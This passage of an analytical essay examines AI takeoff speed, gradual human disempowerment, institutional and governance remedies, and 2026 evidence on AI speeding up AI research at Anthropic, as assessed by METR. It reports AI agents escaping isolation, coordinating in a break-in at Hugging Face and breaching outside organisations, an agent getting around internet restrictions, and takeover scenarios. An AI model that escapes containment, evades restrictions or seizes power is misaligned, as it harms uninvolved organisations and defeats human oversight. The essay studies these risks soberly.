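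Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, AI could end this dependence through steps that may each look sensible to the person taking them. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states that rely on oil.

In the early stages, workers could lose economic power without feeling poorer. Suppose output triples while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 20 percent. Total wages stay the same, but workers now have a third of their former share of the economy's purchasing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and think that prosperity could hide it. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

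A government could tax the AI companies and give the money to its citizens. That would protect incomes, but citizens would depend on the state while the state depended much less on them, which would make it easier for the government to take away their rights. Owning shares may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

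Their research programme begins with measuring AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital, and its share of major corporate decisions. They also want to track how much popular culture people still create and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Other projects would strengthen human influence directly, for example through faster democratic procedures, or AI delegates that represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast for that person to follow. The most ambitious part is what they call ecosystem alignment, the study of how a whole civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving human values. They say nobody has a plausible plan for this yet. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also places much of the remedy after development, in how society adopts AI and whether people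 can still meet their basic needs.

Laws that require human oversight would give people more time, but competition would gradually weaken those laws. If two economies start out equal, and one restricts AI and grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 8 percent, the cautious country will have less than a quarter of their combined output after 25 years. The country where people have less influence would then be the more powerful one, so these laws need international agreement to last. That need is the most direct link between a slow takeoff and work on international relations.

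In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story leaves out conflict. Nearly all the feedback in the story makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them and organise. Their expectations can also change events, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect powerful AI, possibly long before it exists. If he is right, technology could advance smoothly while politics changes suddenly, and a forecast of slow takeoff would be little help in estimating how much time institutions have.

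The paper does discuss resistance, but it argues that AI will make it harder. States could use AI to predict and prevent protests, and companies could spend their new wealth on lobbying. These claims are compatible if resistance gets harder over time. Workers can strike effectively while employers still need them, and soldiers can refuse orders while armies still consist of people. Opposition is therefore much more likely to succeed in the first years than twenty years later, which is a reason to collect the proposed statistics soon.

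The same statistics would help to settle the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep control of advanced AI. They would show whether firms and agencies that keep people in charge do better or worse than those that don't. Competition will favor human oversight if it prevents enough expensive mistakes. If oversight mainly causes delay, competition will remove it, and resilience measures that rely on human control will weaken each year.

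### Plans that events may overtake

Institutional work is hard to plan far ahead because a slow takeoff changes the world before it finishes. A law or organisation created at the start may not fit the later world it was meant for. Mass unemployment could bring new parties to power, and they might have no interest in keeping their predecessors' agreements. If an arrangement has a 10 percent chance of becoming irrelevant each year, it has a 59 percent chance of still mattering after five years but only a 12 percent chance after twenty.

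Dafoe accepts much of this. He predicts that any detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years ahead, is almost certain to fail. He still thinks people should try, because they learn things they can use when the real problem arrives. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to agree on control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, events in Eastern Europe, and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious American proposal owed much to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's technical knowledge, but Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the other countries, distorted it and argued for it badly.

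Experts who understood both physics and diplomacy, and whom the negotiators trusted, would have been more useful in 1946 than a blueprint from 1930. Dafoe therefore guesses that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from things besides the written results, such as trained people, credibility and contacts. He offers no data for the figure, and he was building such a field himself. But the argument fits Ord's view that growing a field and improving people's abilities are good uses of the early years, since trained people, unlike treaties, can adapt when the situation changes.

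A plan like Tomasik's needs at least 20 years before the main political stage, but many people who now expect a slow takeoff mean one that lasts only a few years, as Cotra observed. If they are right, nearly all the slow work on institutions would have to happen before takeoff starts, and the time available for it depends on how soon that is.

### Whether a small lead can become decisive

Much of the case for institutional work assumes that a slow takeoff leaves power divided. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputed this, responding to the claim that rivals would stay only slightly behind the leader and could form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo used historical analogies to argue that one project might still gain enough power to dominate the rest. While working on an improved version, he decided that the original argument contained "a big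 mistake" and added a note saying so. The essay is therefore poor support for its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

The shape of growth gives one such reason. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one six months behind. If both double their abilities every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio rises. Let ability be proportional to

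1/(T − t)

where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula would reach infinity for the leader. Ten years before T, the leader is 1.05 times as capable as its rival. One year before, it is 1.5 times as capable, and one month before, 7 times.

This calculation holds the rival's delay fixed at six months. If spies, departing employees and published research spread ideas faster as everything else accelerates, the delay will shrink. A delay that always equals a twentieth of the time left before T would keep the ratio at 1.05. So a small lead becomes decisive only if progress accelerates much more than imitation does. Secrecy, export controls and company mergers all affect whether that happens, which makes them worth studying even for someone confident that takeoff will be slow.

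A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent without conquering anyone. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought give several examples in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A leading company could file huge numbers of patents or buy the best sites for generating power before others see their value, and a leading country could claim resources in space. They compare this with Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land. Their remedies include spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Both are much easier to arrange before anyone has a large lead.

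### Institutional work for a fast takeoff

MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper is mainly about fast change, and it is the best challenge to the idea that only a slow takeoff calls for institutional work. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that total AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power and each unit of it supports ten times as many AI workers. Human research effort, by comparison, grows by less than 5 percent a year. The estimate assumes that these trends continue until AI does as much research as people do. Slow experiments could also hold back progress in some fields.

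"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold acceleration by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People and parliaments would not speed up to match, as if everyone had lived through the real century awake for only about an hour and forty minutes a day. A takeoff that lasts a decade is slow by the calendar, but it would feel very fast to legislators who need three years to pass a law.

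MacAskill and Moorhouse judge whether to work on a problem now by whether the problem, or the best chance to solve it, will come before AI that can help. One objection to working on problems other than alignment is that superintelligence could deal with them better than we could if it is aligned, and that nothing else will matter if it is badly misaligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is true of some work. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. The table applies their test to some of their examples.

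| Problem | Can it wait for later AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI would quickly overtake the early results |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should learn about it now |
| People using AI to seize a country | No | It may happen before superintelligence, which the winners would then control |
| Rules on autonomous weapons and space | Not entirely | Governments are setting precedents now, and they may last |
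| New treaties and institutions | Not entirely | Negotiations take years, and AI may not speed them up much |
| Sharing power between rival countries | No | The winner loses its reason to agree |

Agreements to share power are best made early, while neither side knows who will win, because greater intelligence later can't restore that uncertainty. Suppose two rivals each have a 50 percent chance of gaining complete control, and each values its share of power by the square root of that share. Without an agreement, each expects a value of 0.5. If they agree that the winner will keep 80 percent and give up 20 percent, each expects about 0.67, so both should sign. But keeping the agreement lowers the winner's value from 1 to 0.89, so the winner will be tempted to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard. The early work therefore includes designing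 ways to verify and enforce them, and doing the technical research this requires.

The test also supports projects that make later AI useful sooner. When the paper appeared, officials in the United States and Britain who handle sensitive material often couldn't use the best models, so governments could change their procurement rules and train staff in advance. Developers could decide beforehand what an AI should do if a president ordered it to violate the constitution. Because gradual progress makes it hard to agree that an emergency has begun, governments could choose a trigger now, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

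Takeoff speed affects which kind of institutional work is best more than whether to do it. A fast takeoff favours rules that take effect without further debate, since there may be no time for it. In a slow takeoff, agencies that can collect evidence and revise the rules are more useful, because the first version will probably be wrong. Training people in both AI and government helps in either case.

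Early rules are valuable because they can last, but mistakes in them can last too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major space agreement has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. They want people to start thinking about legal rights for AI systems, which might one day have feelings that matter morally, but they warn that some rights could make it easier for AI to take power gradually. Someone who isn't sure how fast takeoff will be could write review dates into such laws, so that a legislature has to reconsider them if takeoff is slow enough to leave time.

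## What has happened so far: speed and response

The case for a fast takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. The advice to leave slow-takeoff problems to later researchers depends on society responding once the danger becomes visible. Both were guesses in 2014. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence on each, but most of it came from a few companies and covered little more than a year.

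### Measurements inside Anthropic

According to an index Anthropic keeps, the share of its AI research that its own model, Claude, "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the research, not how quickly the company's models improve, and a laboratory could hand a quarter of its projects to AI without finishing any of them sooner.

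Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, contains a more direct test. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration if two things are true. Its models must be improving, or look set to improve, twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold.

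METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

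Then, from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power and efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

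The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported earlier, when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this is because METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

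METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

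There are also reasons to question METR's independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to its close ties with the industry and to the report's release two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may well welcome news before the sale that its products are improving quickly, but it has less reason to welcome METR's other finding, that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

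That finding matters because Anthropic's safety plans depend on the threshold. The company intends to make its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A few days before METR published the review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

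### What a doubling implies

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Let g be the overall speed-up and s the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software progress must then be faster by a factor of

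1 + (g − 1)/s

If the pace doubles and software used to supply half of all progress, software progress has to triple. Finding better software takes researchers' time and compute for experiments, and Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally. In that model, if experiment compute has not sped up, effective labour has to rise by the square of the gain, so tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour.

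The table applies this reasoning to METR's range, on the assumptions that software used to supply half of all progress and that AI caused 80 percent of the increase in pace.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace with only AI's contribution | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | about 2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | about 6 times |
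| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | about 18 times |

Cotra's own estimate is about 10 times, partly because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, leaving ones that take more work. She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. They estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. The public figures are also inconclusive, ranging from 2 to 18 in the table.

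Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, relays another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' abilities. This doesn't contradict METR, which claims only that the growth of training compute didn't speed up. But if Anthropic has been buying much more compute for experiments, researchers could have made the same progress with less help from AI, and the figures in the last column of the table would be too high.

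Even if METR's central estimate is right, a doubling doesn't show that progress can feed itself. Suppose human effort and growing compute would produce one unit of progress a year without help from AI, and every unit of progress lets AI add another f units. The yearly total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

provided f is below 1. With f at 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there. Only if f reaches 1 does the sum grow without limit. METR's central figures imply that f is about 0.42. They are therefore compatible with what the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026, that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

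However, f may not stay constant, because better AI can do a larger part of the research. Raising f from 0.42 to 0.8 would make progress five times as fast as without AI, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the pace again. The trend in f therefore matters more than its current value, and one year of data is weak evidence of the trend. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study, so it isn't confident about this. It also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

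### Tests and ordinary work

The strongest evidence against a rapid speed-up comes from other companies. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with forecasts of the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. For tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time, he finds that the length of real research work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

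Naam thinks the forecasts go wrong because they rely on benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is full of unclear goals and problems nobody wrote down. He says METR knows about this gap and has been trying to improve its tests.

He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released the same kind of figures, so the best public evidence for and against acceleration comes from different companies and measures different things. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so both could be correct. If AI keeps getting better at solving clear problems but not at choosing which problems to work on, researchers' judgement will limit the process and f will rise slowly.

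Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people and that fully autonomous contributions are still minor, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. McCandlish likewise reads the report as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. The disagreement would be easier to resolve if every large developer published the same two measurements, one on tests and one on a random sample of its staff's projects.

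### Forecasts before and after November

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, so its forecasters have an incentive to notice when events match it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) nevertheless found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

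In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

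METR's report then considerably changed the view of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now focus on the point at which a company would prefer its automated AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

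They calculate that AI's contribution to progress is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. By contrast, the 75 percent figure showed reality behind the scenario as recently as July. The two figures can differ because they measure different things, and a scenario can overestimate test scores while underestimating how much AI helps researchers. This means the new forecast relies heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't fully check.

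Other forecasters remain far more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026. Among those who expected AGI before 2100, the median date was 2050, and the median for people with a strong forecasting record was 2047. The survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. But automating all white-collar work is nearly as strict a standard, so different definitions can explain only a little of the gap of more than twenty years. The survey also predates METR's study, and the Institute thinks recent test results suggest that the typical expert substantially underestimates progress.

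In September, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

Some people who take an intelligence explosion seriously think the AI Futures Project has overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks many forecasters changed their minds in November on evidence they could have accepted months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Paul Christiano went further than the AI Futures Project. In talks and a podcast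 interview that Mowshowitz summarises, he said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

Most of the people whose forecasts shifted recently were responding to the same report, so their agreement is not independent. If METR misread the redacted evidence, those forecasts will all be wrong together. A doubled pace might also be the early part of a slow takeoff, because people who expect smooth progress have long predicted that AI would help with AI research well before it could take over the work.

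### How much safety work has grown

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected safety work to increase, perhaps hundreds of times over, once the danger became visible. The available counts show that safety work has grown rapidly from a very small base.

Spending is the measure of response with the longest record. Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted about $1.75 million of spending on AI safety in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016. In 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million, then worth about $125 million, to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That commitment was about 70 times the spending Farquhar found for 2014, although it was for more than one year and covered work that he might not have counted.

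The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly, at least recently. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people in AI safety, about 600 of them in technical work. If the counts are comparable, the field grew by about 40 percent a year. At that rate it would reach a hundred times its 2022 size in about 2036. The true growth rate may be lower, because part of the increase could come from more thorough counting.

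Judging by publication counts, AI safety research has probably been growing faster than AI research as a whole. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that publications on AI safety, broadly defined, rose by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, or about 33 percent a year, but still made up only about 2 percent of AI papers. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 publications on all of AI in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of 9 percent a year. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, grew faster, from 1,678 in 2014 to about 21,600 in 2025, or 26 percent a year.

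The growth in safety staff looks less encouraging when compared with the pace of AI progress. If safety staff increase by 40 percent in a year while models improve twice as fast as before, human safety work per unit of AI progress falls by 30 percent. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers suggests that AI can make up for some of this, but mainly on failures that people already know how to measure.

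These counts also end before the most alarming events. If the warning period began in 2026, growth between 2014 and 2025 mostly shows how much people would do in advance, whether takeoff is fast or slow. The original prediction was about the additional growth that visible danger would cause.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. These failures affected organisations that had no part in the tests, whereas the failure in Shah's invented story about the restaurant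 tills harmed the company that built the AI.

OpenAI responded to the attack within weeks. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack. Later that month, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused much of the work on its most capable models, and the press reported that it had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

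These decisions are fairly good evidence that a visible failure can change what a company does, even when that means giving up a product. But OpenAI chose when to stop and set its own safety standard for restarting. Its August pause was also too brief to allow much new research, so it could help mainly by giving engineers time to fix known weaknesses.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went beyond repairs, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on risks can keep up. Data from METR's study, which run to October, show Anthropic moving at twice its old pace both before and after the essay appeared. This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since a company needs time to change its plans.

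The first large change came at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described steps Anthropic was taking alone. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of work on the models' abilities. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

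If all of those 100 people worked on alignment, they would add about a sixth to the 600 technical researchers McAleese counted worldwide in 2025. Many will probably work on security instead, and experienced engineers may take months to become useful in a new field. Still, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a warning leading people to move into safety work, and it happened much faster than a university could have trained them. It also supports Shlegeris's view that companies will do much of the safety work themselves once the danger is obvious to them.

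Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a new model, during which staff may not use it for research into the next model's abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* likens this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear plant. The effect depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. A 14-day wait would delay the benefit of each by about a third of that interval, and staff could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

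If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as it was before October 2025, the six-week delay could hold back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. The real effect is probably smaller, because the company can keep improving its existing models during the delay. Amodei calls all these measures experiments and has not committed the company to keeping them.

### Rules and promises

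Governments have mostly left these decisions to the companies. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Amodei notes that the steps it recommends are similar to his earlier proposal for independent evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which could help in a crisis but does not limit what either country builds.

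California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union, meanwhile, postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by a year or more, to December 2027 and August 2028, although those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices. None of these laws limits how quickly a company may use AI to build better AI.

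Amodei proposes a law under which a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further models, except for safety work. If companies kept finishing models every six weeks, the wait would be longer than the time between models, so it would interrupt the feedback from one model to the next far more than Anthropic's own 14-day wait. However, someone would have to decide which models are "much more capable", and a company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none qualified.

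Amodei's plan would also require companies to assess risks before they use a new model internally, and would let regulators block the training or use of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. These rules would cover the period when feedback is strongest, since Anthropic's fastest models were helping its researchers before the public knew they existed. He gives no specific thresholds for blocking a model, so it is still unknown how strict the plan would be. He still opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first.

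In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that such rules would have much force, because he sees little to stop a reluctant company from complying only on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its real decisions. He also says that the evaluators now working inside AI companies lack some of the access that employees have, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR's redactions show the same difficulty, but in its study, outsiders with good access still cast serious doubt within three months on a claim that the public could not test.

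### Whether society is taking up the work

Someone who expects society to respond can point to changes in 2026. Two leading developers interrupted or delayed important training, and one of them moved staff from improving its models to making them safer. Outside evaluators gained access that was hard to imagine a few years earlier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call to slow down. Companies have a financial reason to prevent break-ins by their own agents, so that work will probably continue even if public attention fades.

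A sceptic can answer that nearly all of this came from the companies that create the risk, and that they can reverse it when they choose. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the call to slow down, and Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The companies also have strong reasons to continue, as the size of Anthropic's share sale shows. On this view, developers have mostly changed what they say, made some temporary changes to what they do, and accepted hardly any rules they could not drop next year.

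The sceptic has the better case on rules. The evidence on effort is more mixed and supports only part of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's prediction. A response as large as they predicted would bring in universities, governments and many people who had never worked on AI. So far, the fastest growth has come from a company reassigning its existing staff.

A few months is too short for new people to train or for a legislature to pass a complicated law, so this cannot show that the larger response won't come, though it could still come too late. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, much of the warning period has already passed since July, but if the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are right, the response has another two decades to grow. Anthropic's postponed training run, due to begin in January, will be an early test of whether a company will keep to a slower pace after its own deadline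 has passed.
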